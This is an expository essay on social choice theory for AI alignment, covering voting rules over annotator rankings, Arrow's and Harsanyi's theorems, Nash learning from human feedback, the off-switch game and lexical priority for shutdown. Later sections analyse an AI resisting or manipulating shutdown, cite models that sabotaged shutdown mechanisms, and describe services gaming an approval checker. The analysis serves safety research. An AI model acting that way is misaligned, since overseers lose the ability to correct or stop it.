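The Borda count, a standard voting rule, can avoid picking an answer that many annotators dislike. Suppose 51% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority vote between A and B picks A, which 49% rank last. The Borda count gives A a score of 0.51 and B a score of 0.745, so it picks B, which nobody ranks below second. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. For an assistant that must give roughly the same answer to millions of people, there are good reasons to prefer an answer that few of them object to.

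Even the third answer's influence can be defended, because where people rank it gives developers some evidence of how strongly they prefer A or B. In the original medicine case, everyone who prefers A to B ranks them next to each other, while everyone who prefers B to A puts the referral in between. If we treat the number of places between A and B as a rough measure of strength, 65% of annotators prefer A by one place and 35% prefer B by two, so B wins by 70 to 65. But the measure is crude, because adding a paraphrase of B would widen some of these gaps without changing anyone's feelings.

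A single score is also convenient because developers can fit it from scattered comparisons and then score an answer that no annotator has seen, without comparing it with every other answer. When annotators mostly agree, the assumption that they share the same scores is close to true, and the fitted scores are reliable. The scores always form a consistent ranking, so training has a definite target even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

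Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland answers. An answer that everyone finds tolerable can beat one that many people love and some dislike, which makes the method poorly suited to choosing a poem. Blandness matters less in answers to medical questions, but an assistant trained this way would still tend to pass over the answer about the rare interaction in favour of one that is mildly useful to everybody else.

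## Can a group's preferences be consistent?

A reward model always ranks answers consistently, because it gives each one a number. The annotators it learns from may have no consistent ranking as a group, even if each annotator is consistent. In the medicine case, 40% of annotators rank the direct answer (A), the warning (B) and the referral (C) in the order A, B, C, while 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. So 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, although no single annotator has all three preferences. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the eighteenth century.

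Developers who let the annotators vote on each change to the assistant would be in the same position as the car buyer. If the assistant starts with A, 60% would vote to replace A with C, 75% would then vote to replace C with B, and 65% would vote to bring back A. If the developers hold only two votes, they can decide the result by choosing the order, because the answer left out of the first vote always wins the second. For example, if A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C.

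### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, and a cleverer rule might avoid the cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any such rule must give up something else that looks reasonable. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise his conditions, which conflict whenever there are at least three options:

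- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's preferences are complete and transitive.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's preference between A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on where they put C. Arrow's name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives. (It is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)
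- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences become the group's whatever the others want.

A short argument shows the conflict if we also require the rule to treat all annotators alike and all answers alike. Suppose two of three annotators prefer one answer and the third prefers the other. The rule can follow the majority, follow the minority, or declare a tie, and by the fourth condition it must then do the same for every pair of answers. If the three rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, following the majority produces the cycle, and following the minority produces the same cycle in reverse. Declaring a tie also fails. If two annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B, then A ties with C and B ties with C, so A must tie with B, even though all three annotators prefer A to B. Arrow reached the same conclusion from the much weaker requirement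 that there is no dictator.

Every method therefore violates at least one condition. Majority voting violates transitivity. Following one annotator, or one chief executive, violates the ban on dictators. A utility function that designers fix without consulting anybody violates unanimity, because it may rank A above B even if everybody prefers B. The Borda count, which standard reward modelling follows, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

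Developers could also give up the first condition and hope that annotators' rankings follow a pattern. Suppose the answers run from least to most cautious, A, B, C, and each annotator likes answers less as they get further from her favourite in either direction. Majorities then can't form a cycle. In the medicine case, the 25% who rank the answers C, A, B break the pattern because they put the middle answer last. If they ranked them C, B, A instead, 60% would prefer B to A and 75% would prefer B to C, so B would beat both. But the 25% had a sensible reason for their ranking, so developers can't dismiss it as a mistake.

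Conitzer and colleagues conclude that to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes, we have to let C influence the ranking of A and B. Many rules do this, but they can pick different winners. In the medicine case, the Borda count picks B. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes to those annotators' next choice, so A wins by 65 to 35. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 60% who prefer C to A, and also picks A. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which these three methods pick three different winners.

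### How often do majorities form cycles?

Arrow's theorem shows that a rule must fail for some combination of rankings, but that combination may be rare. An and Du criticize the classical theory more generally for offering guarantees that usually cover the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They then model annotators' rankings as partly random, with better answers more likely to rank near the top. With three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

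If three annotators rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ten answers contain 120 different sets of three, so we should expect between six and seven cycles on average. A language model can write far more than ten answers to a question, which would raise the expected number further.

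A cycle among three bad answers does no harm if a good answer beats them all, which makes this result less worrying. Real disagreement may also be less random than in the model. If annotators differ mainly in how much caution they want, their rankings may follow the pattern that rules out cycles.

Few studies have directly measured cycles in people's judgements of AI answers. To find a cycle, researchers need several people's judgements on every pair among three answers, and preference datasets often have only one judgement per pair. The closest evidence is about whole models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports an analysis of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people compared 20 models. Three of the lower-ranked models formed a cycle, although the overall ranking mostly matched the leaderboard's.

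Other studies have looked for cycles where the "voters" are not people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses measurements of a model, such as its accuracy and speed, as the voters. It found at least one cycle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test, though it searched every set of three measurements out of six and so had many chances to find one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) collected a few hundred cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one comparison to the next. These cycles are useful for testing training methods, but they don't show how often cycles arise on their own.

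A single AI judge can also contradict itself. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports rates of cyclic judgements of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four other AI judges produced no cycles for the median document. The cycles came from a few documents, typically ones where the compared texts differed only subtly in quality. If human majorities behave similarly, they will form cycles rarely when one answer is plainly better, and more often when several good answers have different strengths, as in the medicine case.

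### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules use only rankings. The economist John Harsanyi started from richer preferences in 1955 and got a more encouraging result. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain it, he assumed that every person obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group does too, and that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever everybody does. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions:

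U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights w are the same for every outcome x. The group's utility is a weighted sum because expected utility is an average. If a lottery gives even chances of two outcomes, each person's utility for the lottery is halfway between her utilities for the two outcomes, and the same holds for the group's utility. Unanimity makes the group's utility depend on the individuals' utilities, and a weighted sum is the only way to combine them that always preserves these halfway points.

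Harsanyi's result doesn't contradict Arrow's. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of rankings into a group ranking, whereas Harsanyi assumed that the group already has consistent preferences and worked out what form they must take. To use Harsanyi's formula, developers need to know how strongly each annotator feels and how much weight each should get.

Suppose each annotator's favourite answer is worth 1 to her and her last choice is worth 0. The rankings don't show what her middle answer is worth. The table adds up the annotators' values, weighted equally, for three possible values of the middle answer.

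| Worth of the middle answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to everybody | 0.525 | **0.55** | 0.425 |
| 0.9 to the 25% who rank A second, 0.1 to the rest | **0.625** | 0.39 | 0.285 |
| 0.9 to the 35% who rank C second, 0.1 to the rest | 0.425 | 0.39 | **0.565** |

The annotators rank the answers the same way in all three rows, but each row has a different winner. (The first row repeats the Borda scores, because the Borda count in effect assumes that the middle answer is worth half.) To tell the rows apart, developers would have to ask about gambles, as with the traveller. For example, they could ask an annotator who ranks the answers A, B, C to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C.

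Even with those answers, we would not know how much weight to give each annotator. Setting everyone's favourite at 1 gives an annotator who barely cares the same weight as one whose health depends on the answer. If the 25% count double in the first row, C wins with 0.675 against 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group and wants the highest expected utility. But equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities are already on a common scale, and neither comparisons nor gambles provide one.

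The theorem also requires everybody to have the same beliefs. Two football fans who each give their own team a 90% chance of winning will both want to bet $10 on the match, because each expects to gain $8. If their utilities are amounts of money and have equal weight, the bet leaves their total utility unchanged whoever wins. The group is therefore indifferent to a bet that both its members want, which violates unanimity.

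### Choosing by lottery

When majorities form a cycle, any single answer the developers choose will lose a vote to some other answer. They can avoid this by choosing at random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to one who always picks paper, but on average nobody can beat a player who picks each a third of the time. A maximal lottery applies the same idea to majority votes by giving each answer a probability, set so that no other choice, random or not, beats the lottery in average vote margin.

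In the medicine case, A beats B by 30 points (65 minus 35), B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. Against a rival that always gives A, the lottery loses by 30 when it draws B and wins by 20 when it draws C, so it breaks even only if C is one and a half times as likely as B. Against a rival that always gives B, it wins by 30 when it draws A and loses by 50 when it draws C, so A must be five-thirds as likely as C. The only probabilities that fit both ratios are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. The lottery then also breaks even against a rival that always gives C, since the expected loss from drawing A (0.5 × 20) equals the expected gain from drawing B (0.2 × 50).

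Halpern and colleagues explain that a maximal lottery always exists, by another theorem of von Neumann's, and that if one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that answer. Exact duplicates don't affect the lottery, so two identical copies of B would share B's 20%, but near-duplicates can still affect it. If a small majority prefers a paraphrase to the original and the two do equally well against everything else, the paraphrase takes the whole share.

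Oddly, the lottery can also raise an option's probability when that option loses support. Suppose 5% of the annotators change their ranking from A, B, C to A, C, B. Only the margin of B over C changes, falling from 50 points to 40, yet B's probability rises from 20% to 22%. The lottery includes B to counter C, and B now needs a higher probability to do so because it beats C by less.

### Nash learning from human feedback

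Developers can't work out a lottery by hand for every question a user might ask. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a language model towards such a lottery without scoring each answer separately. Developers first train a preference model that estimates, for two answers to the same question, the chance that a random person prefers the first. Two copies of the language model then compete, each learning to write answers that people would prefer to the other's.

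If the first copy always gives A, the second can win 60% of the time with C. The first can respond with B and win 75% of the time, and the second can respond with A. Neither has a reason to change when both give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, because no other mixture would then win more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium. For a single question with a limited list of answers, this mixture is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers train one model against its own earlier versions and, as in RLHF, penalise it for moving too far from where it started.

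The maximal lottery also limits the loss of average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain, citing a theorem by Gölz and colleagues, that it is the voting method described in the last section. With one comparison from each person, it keeps distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility, essentially as low as any method can.

The guarantee still holds with the penalty for moving away from the original model, as long as we compare the result with models that move no further. Standard RLHF has no such guarantee. In the last section's example, where the assistant couldn't give the most popular answer, standard RLHF chose B, which only 3% of people wanted, over A. About 71% of choices between A and B would favour A, so Nash learning would choose A if it had enough direct comparisons of the two to learn this.

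Liu and colleagues also see the method as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that it mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority, and that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. In their random model with three annotators, quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance that there is a winner. But the method can still ignore a large minority. It always gives A in the earlier example, where 51% of annotators rank A first and 49% rank it last. The lottery's probabilities also don't match the size of each group. In the medicine case, 35% of annotators put the warning first, but the assistant gives it only 20% of the time.

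### The price of random answers

With this lottery, two patients who asked the same question could get different answers purely by chance. Conitzer and colleagues think this could be fairer on controversial questions, where any fixed answer leaves out considerations on one side. Language models already choose their words partly at random. The fairness argument suits politics better than medicine, because a patient who gets an unhelpful answer isn't compensated by someone else getting a helpful one. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest showing the user a small set of answers that together reflect what people want. This seems better for medicine, but an AI that has to act, for example by deciding whether to book an appointment, can't always do several things at once.

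The assistant would also become inconsistent. Given only two options at a time, it would always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function fits these choices. If the assistant traded cars the same way, the dealer could take its money.

Several rankings together can still explain the behaviour, as the annotators' three rankings do here. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model whose pairwise choices form cycles may likewise be switching between orderings that are each consistent. A statistical method can recover these orderings from the mixed choices.

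### Norms for each role

Arrow, Harsanyi and the designers of Nash learning all take people's preferences as given and look for a way to combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake, because people's choices can express different things. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy an assistant that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developers can count these votes to learn what users would enjoy, but not to decide what the assistant should do, because the count ignores the copyright holders' claim. It may be fairer to give the copyright holders a veto. Likewise, when annotators judge whether an answer is harmful, it may be better to give more say to the people it could harm.

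Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train each system to follow norms for its role that the people it affects could agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would follow norms for good assistants. Annotators already do something like this when their instructions ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they like. In the medicine case, developers could ask what a good assistant owes to someone thinking of stopping a medicine. Annotators who disagree about A, B and C might still agree that the assistant should name the serious risks in plain words and leave the decision to the patient. Developers could then write a fourth answer that follows this norm, and all three groups might accept it.

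People may not agree on norms either, and if they vote, majority preferences can form cycles here too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. They add that people who disagree can often use separate systems with little harm to anyone else, so disagreement is most dangerous when a system seriously affects outsiders. They also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on how to weigh everybody's utilities. That is plausible, since a norm against hiding serious risks doesn't require anyone to compare one patient's relief with another's annoyance. The hypothetical negotiation is less convincing, because someone has to judge what people would agree to, and that person holds much of the power that a real negotiation would have shared among the participants.

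### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that some preferences should not count at all. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An assistant that endorsed physical punishment wherever that view is common would endorse something its developers publicly condemn. Kazeev and Phan don't trust negotiation to solve the problem, because people with such values could write them into the agreement.

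One proposal is to set minimum requirements that no one's preferences can override. Under this proposal, the AI should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It may not break any of these three constraints to gain some other benefit. For example, it may not exaggerate how well a medicine works, even if the exaggeration would improve a patient's health by getting her to take it more reliably. If no useful answer meets the constraints, the AI should refuse. Within these limits, it can adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences in values, such as how much weight to give to family and how much to individual choice.

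Kazeev and Phan defend the floor against the possible objection that it reflects one culture's values. They argue that we can check each part of it against something other than opinion. We can check accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. By contrast, they think we can settle questions about gender roles only by asking people.

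This defence works well for accuracy but not for their example of physical punishment. According to the figures they cite, hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness doesn't rule it out. Requiring accuracy stops the assistant from telling a parent that hitting is harmless. But a parent who knows about the harm and cares more about obedience hasn't made a factual mistake. To exclude her preference, developers have to judge which results matter, and Kazeev and Phan accept that people can legitimately disagree about contested goals. The floor doesn't settle the medicine case either, because a direct answer, a warning and a referral can all be accurate, honest and lawful.

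Pluralists, who want AI to reflect a range of human values, can reply that they never proposed to include every preference. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that prominent pluralist proposals already exclude hateful or unreasonable answers. Their main objection is that these proposals put representing people's values ahead of such limits. If both sides accept limits, they still have to decide who sets them. Conitzer and colleagues argue that consulting a wide range of people will produce a fairer result, that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, and that more people will accept a system they helped to shape. A small team that sets the limits alone loses these advantages. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that published limits are easier to challenge than the hidden preferences of the annotators a company happened to hire. They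 want affected communities, researchers and regulators to be able to contest the limits. Somebody would then have to decide which challenges succeed, and if a panel ranks three or more versions of the limits, Arrow's theorem applies to the panel.

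## Can an AI act on several objectives, or on doubt about one?

Voting rules and weighted sums reduce people's preferences to one ranking, or one lottery, before the AI acts. Developers could instead give the AI several utility functions without combining them. The AI might treat these as competing guesses about what people want, or as different aims that all matter. Suppose an assistant has one function that rewards frankness and another that rewards caution. It can ask the user which she wants and drop the other if it treats the two as guesses. But if both are aims, the user may reply that she wants both, and the assistant still has to choose an answer.

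### An AI that is unsure what people want

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share one utility function, but only the human knows what it is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues take three principles for such an AI from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

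*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide, in which case she either allows the plan or switches the robot off. She knows how much the plan is worth to her, but the robot doesn't.

Suppose a clinic's scheduling system is considering a plan to move 50 appointments. The plan is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the system asks the manager first and she never errs, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking has an expected utility of 6. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, that falls to 4 (0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10). If she is wrong 40% of the time, it falls to 2, the same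 as acting at once.

The table repeats the calculation for higher chances that the plan is good.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask a manager who never errs | Ask one who errs 20% of the time | Ask one who errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

With these payoffs, asking the manager is better than acting whenever the probability that the manager judges the plan correctly is higher than the probability that the plan is good. If the system is certain that the plan is good, asking a manager who sometimes errs can only make things worse.

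This system is fully coherent. It maximises expected utility and treats doubt about the manager's preferences like doubt about any other fact. It lets her switch it off because her decision gives it information it lacks. Designers therefore don't have to give up consistent preferences to get an AI that accepts correction. They need what *The Off-Switch Game* calls a somewhat rational human and a robot that is uncertain about what she wants.

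### Does the deference last?

As the system learns from the manager's decisions, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to ask. Suppose she errs 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, and approves the plan to move 50 appointments. She is four times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one, so her approval raises the chance that the plan is good from 60% to 86%. When the same plan comes up the following week, acting is worth 7.1 and asking is worth 6.6, so the system no longer asks. If she then tries to switch it off, her objection cancels out her earlier approval and the chance falls back to 60%. Acting is still worth 2 and being switched off is worth 0, so by its own calculation the system would do better to stop her from using the switch.

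Carrying on is defensible if the system's figures are correct, because by this point it judges the plan better than she does, and she gains on average when it ignores her. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the figures are wrong. If the system overestimates how often she errs, or if none of the utility functions it considers is hers, it may grow confident in a mistake, and the same calculation will then lead it not to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could choose starting beliefs that favour deferring, and how the results change when the human and the AI interact repeatedly.

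The AI stops deferring sooner if asking questions lowers the manager's utility. If each question lowers it by 1 unit, asking isn't worthwhile once the plan has more than a 90% chance of being good, even if the manager never errs. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, an AI that has no uncertainty will never defer to anyone. They conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not penalise the AI for communicating with her. Developers who train an assistant on user ratings may penalise it by accident, since users probably give lower ratings to an assistant that keeps asking questions.

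The argument also assumes that the manager and the system agree about the facts. Suppose she rejects the plan because she knows that a doctor will be away next week. A system that doesn't know this might conclude that she dislikes moving appointments. Benavoli and colleagues cite work by Garber and colleagues and acknowledge that such differences in belief undermine the guarantees for both the original game and their own version.

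### Why the AI has to represent its doubt

Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general version of the result in the table. In their game, the human first sends the AI comparisons between options, and the AI estimates her utility function from them. The AI then proposes a new option and can carry it out, keep things as they are, or defer to her.

If she never errs, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. She picks the better option in every case, and the average of the better of two values is never lower than the better of the two averages. If she sometimes errs and the AI is uncertain, the answer depends on the numbers, as it did for the clinic. If she sometimes errs and the AI has no uncertainty, deferring is never the best choice. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for an AI to defer to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch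 Game* (2017), for example, an irrational human always picks the worse option. Asking such a manager about the first plan would be worth −4, however uncertain the system was. (Benavoli and colleagues consider that model of irrationality unrealistic.)

Here, "no uncertainty" means that the AI does not represent any doubt about its estimate, which can still be wrong. A standard neural network that gives each option a single score, for example, does not record how far off that score might be. An AI that simply maximised the score would never defer to a fallible person, even if it had learned from only a handful of comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 comparisons containing errors. A learner that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three other learners tracked their uncertainty with different degrees of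 accuracy but made similar decisions, so even a rough record of uncertainty seems much better than none.

The result applies to a system that uses its estimate of people's utilities to decide whether to ask. Most current assistants don't do this, because they don't use the reward model when they answer a user. An assistant trained on single scores may still have learned to ask questions, if annotators liked answers that included them. The theorem works better as advice for designing an AI that plans by maximising a learned utility function.

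Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the human has no reason to lie about her preferences, because the AI is trying to satisfy them. They expect deception to become possible with more people, as the medicine case shows. Under the Borda count, the warning (B) wins with 0.55, against 0.525 for the direct answer (A). Suppose a quarter of those who rank the answers A, B, C falsely report A, C, B. B's score drops to 0.50 and C's rises to 0.475, so A wins, which is the answer these annotators prefer. An AI that learns from many people may therefore have to allow for tactical misreporting.

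### Several aims at once

Suppose the assistant has separate scores for frankness and caution. The direct answer gets 9 for frankness and 1 for caution, the referral gets 1 and 9, and the warning gets 6 and 6. To merge the scores, developers would have to decide how many points of caution equal one point of frankness. An assistant that keeps the scores separate can still rank some answers. For example, it can rank the warning above a fourth answer that gets 5 and 5, because the warning scores higher on both.

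An agent's incomplete preferences are usually represented by a set of expected utilities. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) explain in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* that the agent can't rank two options when members of the set order them differently. The members can differ in their probabilities as well as their values, so an agent might be unable to rank two treatments because it has conflicting aims or because it knows too little about their effects.

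Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for choosing from a list. In the first, the agent rejects an option only if another is better on every score, so it keeps the direct answer, the warning and the referral but rejects the fourth answer. In the second, the agent keeps an option only if it comes top on at least one score. It then keeps the two extremes, the direct answer and the referral, but rejects the warning, a compromise that would win if the two scores had equal weight, with an average of 6 against 5.

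Neither rule always narrows the choice to one option. If we treat the three groups of annotators in the medicine case as three utility functions, they don't agree about any pair of answers, so the assistant can't reject any of the answers. Adding people makes agreement rarer. If each of 20 people independently has an 80% chance of favouring a change, all 20 will favour it only about 1% of the time.

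In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the assistance game, the AI takes no action when its utilities leave it undecided. They prove that their results about deference also hold for people with several utilities, as long as those people can say that two options are incomparable, since forcing them to choose would make them look error-prone. They also expect an AI to defer more often when it has to learn several utilities, because that is harder than learning one. Waiting is fine when the assistant is drafting a letter, but it may be the worst choice for a patient who has just had a bad reaction to a medicine.

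The AI then needs a further rule, such as picking at random from the options that remain. People seem to do something similar, using a secondary standard or chance to choose among the options they can't rule out. An agent like this can avoid the money pump for incomplete preferences by remembering what it has turned down. But the developers still have to choose the tie-breaking rule, and in the medicine case that rule alone would determine what the AI does.

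### A gamble that every aim favours

An agent that relies on agreement among its utilities has a problem with gambles, because it can favour a gamble without preferring any of the possible outcomes to what it already has. Lederman imagines a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She can't rank gaining four apples and losing two oranges against keeping what she has. The same is true of gaining four oranges and losing two apples. Someone then offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she gets. On average, she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. Both her utilities therefore favour the coin toss, even though she will end up with one of the two trades and prefers neither to what she has.

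Preferring the coin toss would therefore violate Negative Dominance, Lederman's principle that a preference between lotteries requires a matching preference between some of their prizes. The consumer might try to satisfy it by refusing to judge lotteries by their averages. Lederman shows that the independence axiom leads her back to the coin toss anyway, if she is indifferent to fair bets in one kind of fruit:

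1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples. The same is true for oranges. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a lottery with a one-quarter chance each of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges.
2. Improve two of the prizes. If she loses four apples, she now also gets four oranges, and if she loses four oranges, she also gets four apples. By independence, she prefers this lottery to what she has.
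3. In two of the four cases, she now gains four oranges and either keeps her apples or loses four. By her attitude to fair bets, this is as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two cases are likewise as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
4. By independence again, the whole lottery is as good as the original coin toss. She must therefore prefer the coin toss to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

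The argument still works if she dislikes risk or values each extra apple less than the last, given some weaker assumptions about bets involving only one kind of fruit. Some such assumption is necessary, because Lederman also proves that independence and Negative Dominance are compatible without one.

A designer who accepts the background assumptions has to give up either independence or Negative Dominance. Agents that rank lotteries by agreement among expected utilities satisfy independence, so they take the coin toss. Lederman proposes a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and judges a lottery by its average only if all its possible prizes can be ranked against one another. He proves that the theory is consistent, but he has not found a simple formula for the preferences it allows. Without one, the theory would be harder to program.

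The choice may matter less for an AI that makes many similar decisions. After 1,000 independent coin tosses, the consumer would almost certainly have about 1,000 more apples and 1,000 more oranges, a result she clearly prefers. An assistant that answers thousands of similar questions is in a similar position, provided that a gain for one user can make up for a loss to another. Negative Dominance seems more attractive for a single irreversible decision, because no later decisions can offset a loss.

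### When one aim outranks another

Developers can also keep two objectives separate and rank one above the other. Under lexical priority, an agent compares options on the higher objective first and considers the lower one only if they tie, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by second letter only when their first letters match. The resulting ranking can be complete and transitive, but it violates continuity. For example, someone who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for an extra candy bar gives survival lexical priority over candy. No single utility function can represent her preferences over lotteries, because no finite number of candy bars makes up for any risk of death.

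Benavoli and colleagues want to use this structure for shutdown instructions. Their goal is an AI that shuts down when told to, does not try to cause or prevent the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some 2025 language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

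Suppose developers give an AI 100 points for following a shutdown instruction and up to 10 points for each task it completes. With five tasks left, it would give up at most 50 points by shutting down, so it obeys. With 11 tasks left, it could give up 110 points, so it may block the shutdown. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which this happens. An infinite bonus would always make it obey, but the AI would be useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so it couldn't tell better work from worse.

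Lexical priority avoids this by keeping two scores. The first is 1 if the AI follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures its work. An option with scores of 1 and 3 beats one with 0 and a million, but loses to one with 1 and 5. The first score depends on what the person has said, so shutting down gets a 1 if she asks for it, and carrying on gets a 1 if she doesn't.

Benavoli and colleagues think developers should build in the first score and learn only the second from people. Comparisons are a poor source for the first because the data may not record what the person had asked for. If most of the examples come from people who wanted a shutdown, the AI will learn that people prefer shutdowns and will try to cause them, whereas if most come from people who wanted it to continue, it will try to prevent shutdowns. The proposal combines a small fixed objective with a larger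 one that can change as people's judgements do. Kazeev and Phan's minimum requirements have a similar structure.

The drawback of lexical priority is that the lower objective counts only when options tie on the higher one. Ties are common if the higher objective is a yes or no, but probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put "do not kill" above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot may refuse to drive out for a coffee. If it had to choose between two routes, it would take a ten-hour detour to reduce the risk from 2 in a billion to 1.9 in a billion. Developers could make it treat all risks below one in a million as equal, but it would then sacrifice almost anything else to bring a risk from just above that threshold to just below it.

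Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown avoids most of these problems because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. This holds as long as obedience is certain. But if the first score counts the probability of obeying, and the AI's choices slightly affect whether it will receive a future instruction, exact ties on that score disappear here too, and the AI might spend all its time testing its receiver.

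Their proof also takes the person's instruction as given. An AI gets a first score of 1 whether it obeys an instruction to stop or an instruction to continue. If it can influence which instruction it receives, its interest in the task therefore gives it a reason to persuade her not to stop it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the effects of time, and mention Thornley's observation that an agent might give something up now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later.

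### Checking plans against a model of approval

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI needs an overall objective. He proposes a collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation system may need extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but its task is only to translate. No single service would have to weigh all human concerns against one another.

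Drexler would check a service's plans with a separate model that predicts human approval and disapproval, to keep the service from doing its job in an unacceptable way. Developers could train this model on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy, which contain vast numbers of human reactions to real and imagined events. They could also invite the public to find cases the model gets wrong, and train it further on those. For example, before the clinic's system moved 50 appointments, the approval model could predict that patients who had already waited months would object to waiting longer.

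Drexler expects the model to be better at predicting whether people will care about something than whether they will approve. When it predicts that people will care but can't confidently predict whether they will approve, the system can ask someone. This resembles an assistance game, except that the uncertainty is in a separate checker and the service itself does not have to maximise human utility.

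Drexler acknowledges that the approval model can assess only the consequences described to it. It could reject a plan that involves cancelling urgent surgery, but not one that leads to a cancellation nobody predicted. He thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs. The model would also have to allow for differences between people, including what they think of one another's preferences. If 65% of people approve of a plan and 35% object, somebody has to decide whether it passes.

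A service may also learn to get around the check. If developers reward it for plans that score highly with the approval model, they recreate the over-optimisation that affects reward models. A pass-or-fail result gives the service less to exploit, but if it can keep revising a rejected plan, it may find a harmful version that the model wrongly passes. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and not using the model's results to train the service.

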